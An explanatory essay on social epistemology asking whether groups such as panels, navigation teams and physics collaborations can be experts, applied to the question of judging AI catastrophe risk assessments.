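# Groups and institutions as experts: can a panel know about AI catastrophe what no member knows?

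## What it would mean for a group to be an expert

Group expertise is expertise that belongs to a group as a whole, whether or not any single member has it. The idea comes from social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from and with one another. Philosophers long studied knowledge mainly in individuals, more or less apart from their surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) describes a part of the field that treats bodies such as courts and scientific panels as believers in their own right, and asks when their beliefs are justified and how far that justification depends on what the members believe. People already talk about groups this way when they say that a jury thought the defendant guilty or that a panel has concluded that a drug is safe, usually without asking who holds the belief.

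Whether a group can be an expert becomes a pressing question when an answer draws on more fields than one person can master. One example is the likelihood of AI catastrophe, meaning very large-scale harm caused by AI, in the next fifty years. Studies use different thresholds for "very large-scale", and a probability means little until one knows which threshold it refers to. The likelihood depends on what AI systems will be able to do, which is a matter for computer scientists. It also depends on whether thieves or hostile states could get hold of the systems, how hard commercial pressure pushes companies to release them early, and what governments would do after a first serious accident. Security specialists, economists and political scientists know about these things, but each of them may know rather little about the other fields. A machine-learning researcher or an economist who answers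 a composite question like this with a single number is an amateur for much of the calculation.

So either nobody is an expert on AI catastrophe, or the expert is a group. The second answer is more comfortable and easy to accept too quickly. A group of distinguished people from the right departments may or may not amount to an expert. To judge whether it does, we need a definition of expertise that could, at least in principle, apply to a group.

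### From expert people to expert groups

Much of the later argument starts from the definition in Goldman's *Experts* (2001). Goldman was defining cognitive experts, people who know a lot, as opposed to accomplished violinists or billiards players. Such an expert has more true beliefs about the domain than most people, fewer false ones, or both. The expert can also answer new questions correctly by drawing on the relevant part of this knowledge or on an outside instrument or data bank.

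Goldman required an expert to meet a minimum standard as well as be better informed than most people. If nearly everyone has many false beliefs about a subject and Jones avoids a few of them, Jones is better informed than most people but still not an expert. The minimum matters a good deal for AI catastrophe, since anyone who has read two or three long reports on it is probably better informed than most people. Goldman conceded that it is very vague how high the minimum should be.

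He also separated a field's principal questions from questions about the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who knows the evidence and the opinions thoroughly but is largely wrong on the principal questions is an expert only in a weak sense. For example, a panel could know everything about who has argued what on AI catastrophe, and which experiments they cite, and still be no better than anyone else at judging how likely the catastrophe is.

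In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, Croce changed both parts of the definition. He developed Goldman's remarks about new questions into the claim that experts are there to advance their field by offering true answers to its disputed questions. He also dropped the clause about having fewer false beliefs. People who work on hard problems make errors that people who ignore those problems avoid. A herbalist who suspends judgement on all conventional medicine has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer drug, while the oncologists testing it probably have several, but people would still rather consult the oncologists.

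Croce, in *For a Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, argues that an expert needs "research-oriented abilities" as well as more true beliefs than most people have, because someone could simply memorize the beliefs. These abilities include curiosity, thoroughness, open-mindedness and the courage to defend an unwelcome result, and they allow a person to find new problems in the field and make progress on them. Croce does not include the ability to teach laypeople. A chemist who publishes important results is an expert even without students or social skills, and someone who knows a little about Caribbean music can teach a friend who knows nothing about it without being an expert.

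That last point matters for assessment bodies, the institutions whose job is to review the research on a question and tell governments and the public what it shows. On Croce's account, they could do this very well and still not be experts if they could not make progress on open questions.

Croce then applies the definition to groups. A group is an expert in a field when it holds more true beliefs about the field than most people and groups do, and has the research-oriented abilities. These include curiosity and courage, which seem to belong to persons, so Croce borrows an account of group traits from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. On this account, a team of biologists is open-minded if its members jointly commit themselves to open-mindedness and the team then reliably gives rival theories a hearing and reconsiders its own when the evidence goes against them. The same biologists may be closed-minded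 outside the team. Another philosopher, Sean Cordell, objected that individuals still make these commitments, even if they make them in their institutional roles. Croce grants that every member has to do his or her part but denies that every member must therefore have the trait. That seems right. For practical purposes, the reliable behaviour is the more useful half of the account, because outsiders can observe it more easily than the members' commitments. They can see, for example, whether a panel revised its draft after criticism.

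However, the definition omits Goldman's requirement that an expert have some minimum number of true beliefs. On a subject where most people and most groups know little, a group with the right habits and a modest number of true beliefs would therefore count as an expert. It is also unclear how to count a group's true beliefs before deciding what it means for a group to believe something.

### What a group believes

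On the summative view, to say that a group believes or knows something is just to say that most or all of its members do. Croce's example is the sales department of the clothing company Zara, which knows that the factory closes at three tomorrow if most people in the department know it.

On the non-summative view, a group can believe or know something that few or none of its members believe or know. Croce describes engineers testing a new material for drones. Each runs one part of the test and enters the results into a computer, which combines the data and reliably predicts that the material is resilient enough. Croce holds that the team knows the material is resilient enough, even though no single engineer knows it. This is a small case of distributed cognition, in which several people and instruments each carry out part of one piece of reasoning.

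Without the computer, the engineers in this story would have correct measurements but no answer. The computer is the team's integration step, the point at which separate pieces of knowledge become one answer. In other groups, a chairperson or a drafting meeting may do this job. The story stops once the computer has the result, but presumably an engineer then reads the screen and knows the result too, relying on colleagues' work that he or she has not checked. The period in which the team knows the result and no member does may last only a few seconds.

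Croce's main argument for the non-summative view is based on how scientists work. In large interdisciplinary projects, most people do a specific task and only a few analyse the results. When the team publishes, only those few know what it has found. If group knowledge required most members to know, the team would not know its own findings, which is an awkward conclusion. This is a good argument against requiring most members to know, but it gives less support to the idea that a group can know something none of its members knows. Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, defends a position in between, on which some group knowledge goes beyond anything the members know and some does not. That position is sensible for judging real panels because it lets us decide case by case.

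The philosopher Margaret Gilbert proposed that joint commitment, rather than a headcount, determines what a group believes. The members of a committee express to one another their readiness to uphold a statement together, as a body, and once all have done so, it becomes the committee's view. Each member's commitment exists only as part of the joint one, and all of them begin at the same moment. This joint acceptance does not require any member to believe the statement privately, but it obliges them all to act as if it were true when they speak and decide for the committee. For example, members may agree to a sentence in a joint report that none of them much likes.

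Broncano-Berrocal's *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief* describes a standing dispute over whether groups literally have beliefs. "Believers" think they do, while "rejectionists" think that what people call group belief is really collective acceptance. Acceptance differs from belief because it is voluntary. A committee can decide to accept a statement because it is convenient, but a person cannot decide to believe something for that reason.

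Jennifer Lackey, whose work has shaped much of the recent debate about group belief, illustrated this objection with lying, which is asserting something while believing it false. A tobacco company that knows the dangers of smoking and announces that cigarettes are safe is plainly lying. But if group belief is only joint acceptance, and the company's board first jointly accepts that cigarettes are safe, then the company believes what it says and wrongly counts as honest.

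Lackey took the objection to count against non-summative views in general. A review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts that it counts against joint acceptance views but resists the wider conclusion. A group's charter might fix a rule for deriving its conclusions from its members' sincere votes on the separate premises (a form of judgement aggregation). Such a group can reach a conclusion that no member holds, yet its members cannot bring about that conclusion at will, because they can change neither the rule nor what they honestly think. The reply is convincing, and it suggests checking whether the members of any panel that issues verdicts could have changed the verdict simply by preferring a different one.

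### When a group's belief is justified

To be an expert, a group needs justified beliefs, not just lucky guesses. Lackey reached her account of justified group belief through a series of small cases, and she describes several of them in an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine.

One of them seems at first to favour joint acceptance. Every member of a jury has heard, from a reliable source, that witnesses saw the defendant running from the scene with blood on his clothes. The judge rules this out as hearsay. On the admissible evidence alone the defendant looks innocent, and the jury as a group, which may consider nothing else, appears justified in believing that he is. No single juror is justified in believing it, because each knows about the blood. Those who favour joint acceptance explain this by saying that a group's evidence is whatever its members jointly accept as such, and this jury accepted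 only what the court allowed.

The view that a group's evidence is what its members jointly accept fails when the members have bad motives. Lackey imagines that everyone at the tobacco company Philip Morris knows the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer and privately thinks it gives the company reason to print warning labels. For financial and legal reasons, none of them will accept it as the company's reason. On the joint acceptance view, the company then has no such reason. Suppose also that the only studies the members jointly accept are a few honest ones with tiny samples, in which by chance nobody fell ill. The company would then be justified in believing that smoking is harmless. Lackey calls that result absurd and concludes that groups cannot pick and choose their evidence in this way. The case applies readily to AI, where some of the people best placed to assess the risks work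 for the companies that build the systems.

A different problem arises if a group is justified in believing whatever most of its members justifiedly believe. The group can then be justified in believing both a statement and its denial. In one example, ninety-nine prison guards each justifiedly believe that exactly one of three inmates is planning an escape, so the group is justified in believing that somebody is. Thirty-three of the guards justifiedly believe it is Alan, thirty-three Bart and thirty-three Chris. For each inmate, then, sixty-six guards justifiedly believe that he is not the one. The group is therefore justified in believing that it is not Alan, not Bart and not Chris and, since there are no other suspects, that nobody is planning an escape.

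Panels that report probabilities avoid the contradiction, but the underlying problem remains and is harder to see. Suppose that each guard gives 90 percent to his own suspect, 2 percent to each of the other two and 6 percent to there being no plot. The average across the guards is about 31 percent for each inmate and 94 percent that somebody is planning an escape. The second number looks like a firm consensus, but it doesn't show that the guards' reasons contradict one another. Similarly, two halves of a panel could give the same probability of AI catastrophe for opposite reasons, one because it expects one company to pull far ahead of the rest, and the other because it expects that no company will, so that all of them race and cut corners.

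Lackey's own account steers between the headcount and joint acceptance. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, gives it in full. A group justifiedly believes a statement when it meets these conditions:

- A significant percentage of its operative members, the ones who have a role in fixing what the group believes, justifiedly believe the statement.
- The grounds on which they believe it form a coherent set when added together.
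- If the members disclosed all the relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, as their duties to the group and as individual thinkers require, nothing would come out that left the statement insufficiently probable.

Philip Morris fails the first condition because its members do not believe that smoking is harmless, and the guards fail the second. The third condition concerns groups that have not looked hard enough. In Silva's version of such a case, three detectives spend ten minutes investigating a missing painting and conclude from what they have found that someone stole it. Five more minutes would have turned up proof that the curator had moved it for an exhibition. All their evidence supports theft, but their conclusion is still not justified because they should have had more evidence.

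Silva challenges this account with the case of a board whose members study complicated evidence together, come to believe a statement because of it and tell one another so. Some days later, each member can no longer remember all the charts and privately suspends judgement, but assumes that the others have not. They all go on speaking and acting for the board as before. Silva finds it plausible that the board still believes the statement and is still justified, although no member now believes it. He also asks how much discussion the full-disclosure condition assumes. Some evidence might emerge only after months or years of talk, and it seems harsh to call a group unjustified today because of it. On his alternative, a group's justification depends on whether the evidence that enough of the operative members possess, taken together, supports the belief, and on whether the group formed it responsibly.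 Members need not personally hold a justified belief in the conclusion.

On either account, an outsider judging a panel would look at mostly the same things: what evidence the members had between them, whether it was coherent, and whether they did the work. The two accounts differ on the most striking form of group expertise, since Silva allows that a group can be justified in believing something none of its members believes, and Lackey does not.

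A panel on AI catastrophe may not need to know something that no member believes. It may be enough that no member commands all the grounds for the conclusion, which is normal when people work on composite questions. Lackey's account allows for this. A member can justifiedly believe the panel's conclusion while relying on colleagues for the parts he or she cannot check, which philosophers call epistemic dependence. Silva illustrates part of this with another team of detectives. Each has evidence that the first of three suspects named Hank stole the painting, and each may lack the training to follow the others' evidence. They tell one another only that their evidence strongly supports theft. Plausibly the team is justified in believing that there was a theft, even though the detectives never shared the details.

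Silva's detectives are only a partial analogy for experts facing a composite question, because each detective could have closed the case alone. A computer scientist, a security specialist and a political scientist considering AI catastrophe can each settle only one part of the question, so they need some way to combine what they know. Merely announcing how worried they are doesn't do this, and each announcement contains two amateur guesses for every professional judgement.

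Even when a group's members agree for compatible reasons, their agreement can be fragile. The Notre Dame reviewer describes national security advisers who all think a foreign country is stable, some mainly because of its sound economy and others because of its calm politics. If the economy turns bad, it is unclear whether the group has lost its reason for believing the country stable, and the advisers will want different contingency plans. Similarly, if a panel publishes a verdict on AI without its reasoning, readers can't tell whether a new result undermines the verdict.

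### Three questions for any group

On a joint acceptance view, a newly appointed panel has no beliefs of its own until it adopts some, so a definition of expertise that counts true beliefs would deny that the panel is an expert on its first day, however good its answers are going to be. In *What groups can tell us about expertise*, Leitgeb (2025) observes that philosophers have usually discussed expertise with individuals in mind, although groups now perform many of the tasks that individual experts used to perform. Leitgeb argues more generally that truth-based definitions, as they stand, allow group experts as a conceptual possibility and hardly more than that. This should trouble anyone who holds a non-summative view and so expects to find group experts in the world. Leitgeb proposes a revised condition that still ties expertise to truth but makes group expertise more feasible in realistic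 settings.

Nobody can count a panel's true beliefs about AI catastrophe, because the main question is still open. But people can examine how the group works and how well it has answered questions whose answers are known. Goldman requires an expert to have a fund of knowledge and the capacity to use it, and Lackey requires that a group's members have grounds that fit together and survive discussion. These requirements suggest three questions to put to any group that claims expertise.

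1. Does the group cover the fields that the question needs? A panel on AI catastrophe made up entirely of computer scientists lacks part of the fund, however large it is. The people with the missing knowledge must also have a say in what the group concludes, since in Lackey's terms only operative members count.

2. Is there an integration step? Somewhere the separate pieces of knowledge have to turn into one answer, by a procedure that would expose conflicts between the members' reasons. An average of their final opinions combines the opinions and may leave the reasons where they were.

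3. Is there evidence that the group's answers are good? Goldman distinguished being an expert from having the reputation of one, and a group can acquire the reputation through the fame of its members or the government that appointed it. A record of correct answers is the best evidence. For a catastrophe that has not happened there can be no such record on the main question, and a group has to earn trust on nearby questions whose answers come in sooner.

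## A warship's navigation team

The team that works out a large ship's position close to land is one group that does well on all three questions. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) describes such a team on a US Navy helicopter carrier that he calls the *Palau*. The names of the ship and its crew are pseudonyms, but the conversations come from audio recordings. Hutchins was a civilian research psychologist for the Navy and an experienced yacht navigator. In November 1980 he was aboard another ship to study the people who ran its steam engines, went up to the bridge for some fresh air, and became more interested in the navigators. When he began the project in earnest in 1984, he meant to study how individuals think at work. He realized how far the thinking was spread over the team only after his first period at sea.

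On the open sea, one person usually navigates. Near a harbour, the ship has little room to manoeuvre and the calculations can be too much for one person, so a team of up to ten takes over.

### How the team fixes the ship's position

In *Review Symposium*, Keller and Bazerman (1996) summarize the book's account of the cycle that the team repeats, usually every three minutes. On a signal over the intercom, two observers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks that the team has already chosen. Each observer looks through a sight with a compass scale and reads off the landmark's bearing, which is its direction from the ship in degrees clockwise from north. Observers have to know which tower is which and when to read the scale, but not where the ship is. According to Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, a bearing may be just a string of three digits to them.

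The observers report the digits to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in the log and repeats them aloud. The recorder then knows all three bearings but not the ship's position. The plotter, who works at the chart, turns the numbers back into directions. If a lighthouse bears 270 degrees, it is due west of the ship, so the ship must be somewhere on a line running due east from the lighthouse. The plotter draws that line with a tool like a protractor, then does the same for the other two landmarks. The ship is where the lines cross. This is the team's integration step, and it is visible on the chart.

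Two lines are enough to give a position, but the team always draws a third to check the others. Three lines rarely meet at exactly one point, so they usually form a small triangle, which gets bigger if one of the bearings is wrong.

Meanwhile, another member of the team measures the depth of the water, and others compare the visual fix with radar and satellite readings. The plotter also uses the ship's course and speed to project its position at the next fix, which helps the team choose its next landmarks. The navigator and an assistant supervise the work, and the officer in charge of the ship's movements relies on the result. The senior people have usually learned most of the jobs and understand the cycle as a whole. But Keller and Bazerman note that nobody is aware of everything going on in it at any moment.

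### Many errors, nearly all of them caught

The teams made a surprising number of mistakes but detected and corrected virtually all of them themselves, so anyone who saw only the finished fixes would not have suspected it. Seifert and Hutchins give several reasons why the teams caught their errors. The triangle exposes bad bearings. People also work within earshot of one another and correct mistakes in jobs that are not their own.

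Another reason is the order in which people learn the jobs. Newcomers start with the simplest tasks, such as taking bearings, and later move on to the chart. They move through the jobs in the same order as the information does, so a plotter who sees a large triangle has usually been an observer and can guess what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody planned this.

They describe a novice whose ship was west of its harbour at noon. He was asked how much farther west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. He measured off four hours' sailing from the harbour and marked the spot. A more experienced colleague objected that the ship would not be back in time if it went that far. If it was already an hour from the harbour, it had three hours to spare and could go west for only half of them. The colleague could see which problem the novice had solved by mistake, and so could explain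 the right one.

One weakness of the system was that observers treated bearings as digits, so they often passed on numbers they would have recognized as implausible if they had thought of them as directions. Seifert and Hutchins suggested showing observers the full circle of the compass instead of a small part of the scale. Some ships also had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who did none of the calculations and only watched for errors. The drawback is that this person could have done some of the work instead, perhaps with fewer mistakes than the others.

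### What happened when the gyrocompass failed

On one occasion the *Palau* lost steam power while entering harbour, and the breakdown disabled its gyrocompass, the instrument that finds true north. The observers could still measure the angle between the ship's bow and a landmark, but somebody now had to turn that angle into a true bearing by adding three more numbers:

true bearing = angle from the bow + heading on the magnetic compass + deviation + variation

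Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic north and true north. Suppose a tower is 80 degrees to the right of the bow, the magnetic compass reads 20, the deviation is 2 and the variation is 13. The true bearing is then 115 degrees. This sum is easy to do once, but the team needed three bearings for every fix, on a large ship that was still moving.

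A team can divide up such a sum in several ways. Working out each bearing separately takes three additions per landmark, or nine for a fix. If someone first adds the last three numbers to get the ship's true heading, the others can use it for all three landmarks, and the fix takes five additions. The team also has to decide who does each addition and who needs to hear the result.

Hutchins devotes a chapter to how the team reorganized itself. It went through a rather chaotic series of ways to do the calculation and divide it among its members before settling on a stable arrangement that, in hindsight, looked like the work of a good designer. Some parts of the arrangement seem to have come from conscious thought, but the division of labour mostly arose as each person adapted to what looked like his own immediate task, and these adaptations came to fit together. Hutchins concludes that the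 organization discovered the solution before any of its members did.

This result is striking because nobody had the plan that the team was following. But the team had found a way of working, and people can follow a way of working without believing any statement about it. A group's ability to do something that no member could describe therefore does not by itself amount to the group knowing that something is true.

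### What distributed cognition claims

Hutchins treats the team and its tools as a single system that computes. He takes computing to mean passing information from one medium to another and changing its form on the way. The direction of a lighthouse becomes a reading on a scale, then spoken digits, then an entry in the log, and then a pencil line on the chart. Some of these steps happen in people's heads and others on paper, and Hutchins describes them all in the same terms. Surveyors did some of the work long before the ship sailed, by making the measurements that the chart contains.

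A group can therefore be good or bad at thinking in ways no one could predict from its members alone, because much depends on how they are organized. Hutchins doesn't claim that adding people always helps. When he simulated groups using communities of small neural networks, he was surprised to find that more communication didn't always help either.

Individual members of the team still have to think. The observer has to recognize the lighthouse, and the plotter has to understand what a bearing means. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, went much further than the evidence when he took its central lesson to be that cognition has nothing to do with minds or individuals.

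### Does the team know where the ship is?

The philosopher Alexander Bird moves from distributed cognition to group knowledge. He proposes that a group knows something if its structure does for the group what knowing does for a person. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, quote his three conditions. The group must produce statements, have mechanisms that make those statements more likely to be true, and use the statements in what it does or thinks next. The *Palau* meets all three conditions because its team produces positions, checks them with the triangle, and gives them to the officer who directs the ship. The philosopher Søren Harnow Klausen similarly defends an account of group knowledge that does not require members to form a joint intention, because knowledge in real organizations is distributed in more complicated ways.

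Hiller and Randall use the ship to support the non-summative view. They write that the crew as a whole knows the ship's location but no member does, and that asking the members would be useless. This doesn't fit well with the plotter's job, since a plotter who has just drawn three lines could point to where they cross. The plotter lacks first-hand knowledge of the bearings and has to trust the observers for those. So although the *Palau* illustrates epistemic dependence well, it is a poor example of a group knowing a location that no member knows.

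In a clearer test, the members haven't put the pieces together. Jennifer Lackey imagines three Chicago police officers. One knows that a boy is missing, another knows what T-shirt he was wearing that morning, and the third has seen a boy in such a T-shirt walking with a man in a park. Each piece is available to the department, but it would be odd to say that the department knows that this was probably the missing boy. Lackey uses the case against Bird, who at one point wrote that accessibility is what makes knowledge social. She takes this to imply that the department does know. Hiller and Randall agree with her about the case and conclude that access to information is not enough. They then change the story so that the officers send their reports to a central computer, which matches them and prints the result. They say the department then knows, even if the clerk who collects the printout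 never reads it.

*WHAT WENT WRONG*, a Navy training slide, describes a failure at sea that is a counterpart to the original story. Three helmsmen separately noticed trouble with a compass display but did not explain its significance to the people who relieved them. A report reached a junior officer but not the captain. Several people on the ship knew about the fault, but this did not help those in command.

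The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepted that cognition can be distributed, but argued in *Distributed Cognition without Distributed Knowing* (2007) that calling a group and its instruments a cognitive system does not commit us to saying that the system knows anything, let alone that it has a mind. On this view the *Palau*'s team computes a position, and the people who read the chart know it. Shalizi, in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a review of Hutchins's book, similarly says that people can think together, but that this does not mean societies have thoughts.

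In *Who Knows?*, Kallestrup answers this kind of doubt by appealing to ordinary speech. People often say that companies and governments know things. They don't mean it literally when they say that flowers know when to blossom, but they do praise groups for what they find out and blame them for ignoring what they know.

The police case is a reason to be cautious about this argument. People could fairly blame the Chicago department for not connecting its officers' reports even if it did not know what the reports together showed, as Lackey holds and Hiller and Randall also hold. Blame may show only that a group should have organized itself better.

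Kallestrup's own position is that some group knowledge goes beyond what the members know. It rests on cases like this one. A physicist confirms a version of string theory, and a mathematician proves that if this version is correct, parallel universes exist. They never discuss their results but send them to an assistant, who understands neither and publishes a paper that is already written. Kallestrup holds that the team knows parallel universes exist, though none of the three people does.

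Kallestrup adds that such knowledge always depends on the members. He argues that two teams exactly alike in what their members think and do, and in how they work together, would know the same things. Bird disagrees. In one of his examples, a scientist publishes a discovery, and everyone who has read the paper dies or forgets it. Years later another researcher finds it through an index. Bird holds that science knew the result all along. Kallestrup replies that science was only in a position to know it, since otherwise a library fire could destroy the community's knowledge without changing anything about its members.

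Hiller and Randall reject the anchoring claim. They point out that if the police computer broke down without anyone noticing, the officers' minds would be unchanged, but the department would no longer know where the boy was. They are right about the computer, and the same is true of ships, where much depends on whether the compass works. But the philosophers disagree less than it seems about when to trust a group's answer, because they can all accept that the answer is no more reliable than the arrangement that produced it.

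### Why the team was reliable

The *Palau*'s team followed a fixed procedure that everyone had learned through naval regulations and standard training. Its members shared instruments, above all a chart on which every bearing became the same kind of line. Errors showed up within minutes, because a bad bearing enlarged the triangle and the next fix came soon after. A mariner who saw the practice on Navy ships between 1972 and 1987 recalls, in the forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation*, that a second team provided an outside check by plotting the position by radar at the same time.

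These strengths have to be maintained. In *Batten the Hatches* (2026), a study of how military mariners respond to cyber incidents, 5 of the 16 participants were uncomfortable about operating without GPS. Several thought reliance on electronic navigation had weakened the traditional skills they would need as a backup.

A body that judges the risk of AI catastrophe can give itself a fixed procedure, but shared instruments are harder to find. It has no common chart on which to plot a security specialist's view of how easily thieves could steal a system and an economist's view of competition between companies. Both experts can state their views as probabilities, but they have no agreed model for combining them, and the members may disagree about which probabilities matter.

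A panel differs most from a navigation team in how slowly it discovers its mistakes. A navigator's mistake shows up in minutes, while a panel could publish a badly wrong probability of catastrophe over the next fifty years and not find out for decades. The triangle suggests a partial remedy. It exposes errors before the ship hits anything, because the team takes more bearings than it needs to fix the ship's position. A panel with one security specialist, one economist and one computer scientist has no such redundancy. Each member supplies a different part of the answer, and nobody else can check it. To get a similar check, the panel would need several people to estimate the same part independently, by different methods, and would have to treat a large gap between their estimates as a sign of error.

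## Particle physics collaborations and proofs too long for one reader

The plotter in a navigation team has to trust the observers' bearings but has usually done their job and could do it again. Many scientists, by contrast, depend on colleagues whose work they could never do or even follow. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) illustrates this with a physics paper of about three and a half pages that had 99 authors.

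Physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center had fired a beam of high-energy light into hydrogen to study charmed particles, which decay almost as soon as they appear. William Bugg, a co-author, described the work to Hardwig. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. The team split into five regional groups, examined more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events. Of these, 47 involved charmed particles. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years working on a third of the data.

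Bugg said that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment, let alone one person. Many of the 99 authors would not know how the team arrived at a particular number in the paper. A few people who knew the data best wrote a draft, and the team then met to argue about the analysis and the presentation. All the authors were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory if their results required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. Even a person with all these skills who lived long enough to do the work alone would have wasted the effort, because Bugg expected another group to produce a considerably better measurement within three years.

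### Hardwig's dilemma

Hardwig argues that people can have good reasons to believe something because they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. Such reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. For example, the case that a drug works gets no stronger when one more patient learns that doctors have tested it. The chain of trust has to end with people who have the evidence. A patient who doubts a doctor can ask other doctors about him, but this only extends the chain.

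In research, the evidence is often divided among several people. Hardwig describes an arrangement like this one:

- A knows that *m* is true.
- B knows that *n* is true.
- C knows that A knows *m*, and that if *m* is true, so is *o*.
- D knows that B knows *n* and that C knows *o*, and that if both are true, so is *p*.
- E knows that D knows *p*.

Does anyone know *p*? D comes closest, but has to take *n* and *o* from other people. If D still knows *p*, a person can know something without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it. Hardwig calls this knowing "vicariously". If D does not know *p*, perhaps the community of all five does. Hardwig suggested that philosophers might find this easier to accept, since it keeps the old idea that knowing something requires understanding it and having the evidence. If nobody knows *p*, then most modern research never produces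 knowledge.

Some philosophers replied that D does have evidence, namely evidence that B and C are competent and honest. Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, answers that the question is whether D has enough evidence. People can have some justification for a belief but not enough for knowledge.

Miller's example is the eclipse expedition of 1919, after which the astronomer Arthur Eddington announced that the sun bends starlight as Einstein's theory predicts. Some historians argue that he discarded 18 photographic plates without a good scientific reason, while another has defended the decision. Miller imagines two newspaper readers, one in a possible world where Eddington's team did the experiment properly and one in a world where he fudged it. Both see the same headline and form the same true belief, that Einstein was right. Miller holds that only the reader in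 the world with the proper experiment knows it. Since the two readers have the same evidence, the difference must lie in the evidence other people have.

One might object that neither reader knows, since each would have believed the headline whatever Eddington had done. Miller replies that scientists cut corners often enough that this objection would also rule out much of what we ordinarily call knowledge. That could also be a reason to claim less knowledge. But whoever we say has the knowledge, the example shows that how far a headline deserves trust depends on things its readers cannot see.

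### How two collaborations found the Higgs boson

The two collaborations that discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, ATLAS and CMS, were each about thirty times as large as the one in Hardwig's example. Physicists had predicted this particle in the 1960s as part of an explanation of why other elementary particles have mass. Each collaboration is named after the detector it runs at the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. ATLAS published its result in *Observation of a new particle in the search for the Standard Model* (2012), which lists roughly 3,000 authors alphabetically. CMS had about as many.

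A Higgs boson decays too quickly to detect directly, so physicists look for what it leaves behind, such as a pair of photons. Other processes also produce pairs of photons, so physicists calculate the mass a particle would need to produce each pair and check whether one mass comes up more often than those processes would explain. An excess can still arise by chance. By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery only at five standard deviations, meaning that without a new particle, an excess at least that large would turn up about once in 3.5 million tries. ATLAS reported an excess of 5.9 standard deviations and a mass of 126.0 gigaelectronvolts, while CMS reported 5.0 standard deviations and 125.3 gigaelectronvolts. Each mass had an uncertainty of about 0.6, so the two results agreed.

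These figures would mean little if the physicists had kept adjusting their selection of events until an excess appeared, which people can do without noticing. To prevent this, the CMS physicists fixed their selection rules before looking at the new data in the region where the signal might be, a method called blinded analysis.

*The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* (Uygun Tunç, 2023) describes the other checks. Working groups, panels and committees review one another's work at several levels. Members also monitor and cross-check work at their own level, and the collaborations keep detailed records of what they do. ATLAS and CMS check each other's results using different detectors and separate teams. A fault in one detector would be unlikely to produce an excess at the same mass in the other.

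The check is incomplete because ATLAS and CMS use the same accelerator and rely on much of the same theory, but it is still far better than anything available for AI catastrophe. Two panels that read the same reports and consult the same people will tend to agree whether or not they are right, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between ATLAS and CMS.

### Producing knowledge and possessing it

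De Ridder argues in *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge* that scientific knowledge is collective when scientists depend on one another so strongly that only a collective can meet the requirement of justification. The argument can be applied to the ATLAS collaboration. Knowing that the Higgs boson exists requires a justification for believing it. A physicist who studies pairs of photons relies on the people who calibrated the detector, and they rely on others who wrote the software or worked out what ordinary collisions should look like. If any of this work were missing, the physicist's justification would be incomplete, and he or she could not complete it alone. Only the collaboration has the full justification, so on this argument the collaboration, rather than any one member, knows that the particle exists.

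The argument does not depend on what the members believe. Even if all of them were convinced that the particle exists, the justification would still be spread over thousands of people. The argument also does not depend on joint acceptance, because a collaboration could jointly accept a badly supported claim as easily as a well-supported one.

Uygun Tunç agrees that no individual could produce the result but thinks individuals can know it. She finds it absurd to say that only the collaboration knows about the Higgs boson, because then no human being would have learned anything from one of the most successful experiments in history. She finds Giere's claim that the experiment produces knowledge without a knower equally absurd. Like Kallestrup, she thinks a result that survives only in books is not known until somebody learns it again.

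She holds that a collaboration produces evidence but does not form beliefs. She points out that CERN's publication committees are separate from the research, and that their decisions do not depend on what the members believe about the result. A collaboration could in principle decide what to announce by majority vote or leave it to a director, and the evidence would be the same.

She is also unimpressed by the story of the physicist, the mathematician and their assistant, which she attributes to Bird. She remarks that it is unclear what makes the two researchers a team, since nothing in the story would change if both were dead.

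For Uygun Tunç, an individual scientist has expert knowledge of a collaboration's result when four conditions hold:

- The collaboration's research process is a reliable way of getting evidence on the question.
- The scientist can judge whether the resulting evidence supports the claim.
- The collaboration has a reliable process of criticism, and the scientist can find out its outcome, or at least whether anyone has found a reason to discount the evidence.
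- The scientist has made a significant contribution to that criticism.

A technician who keeps the magnets running but cannot judge the evidence does not have this kind of knowledge. An outside physicist who reviews the published result may have it. A physicist who reads and understands the paper but adds nothing to the criticism knows the result only by testimony. This distinction between the two physicists seems slightly odd.

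Uygun Tunç says that this knowledge is not vicarious in Hardwig's sense. It still looks rather like vicarious knowledge, because the scientist takes most of the checks on trust, but she improves on Hardwig by saying when such trust is good enough. She also allows that a group may have a justification of its own, so she and de Ridder need not disagree about how the work of ATLAS supports its claim. They disagree about whether a person who holds only a small part of the justification can have the knowledge. An outsider deciding whether to believe ATLAS can leave that question open and ask whether the research and the criticism were reliable.

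The distinction between producing and possessing knowledge also allows for group expertise without group knowledge. An earlier paper, Uygun Tunç's *We should redefine scientific expertise* (2022), argued that an expert is a reliable informant, one whose statements on a subject are competent, honest and complete, so knowledge and skill are not enough. The social psychologist Diederik Stapel designed sophisticated experiments and then invented the data, which led to the retraction of 59 papers. Uygun Tunç thinks Stapel would still count as an expert on Goldman's definition, although he misled people more effectively than an ignorant person could have.

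If an expert is a reliable informant, then a collaboration is the expert on some questions, because only the collaboration is competent to answer them. In the 2022 paper she held that this expertise belongs irreducibly to the group. By 2023 she thought it consisted of the members' skills and how the members were organized, though no member had all of it. The later view is more plausible and is enough for judging a panel. A panel could be an expert on AI catastrophe in this sense even if it had no beliefs of its own, provided its members and procedures made it a reliable informant.

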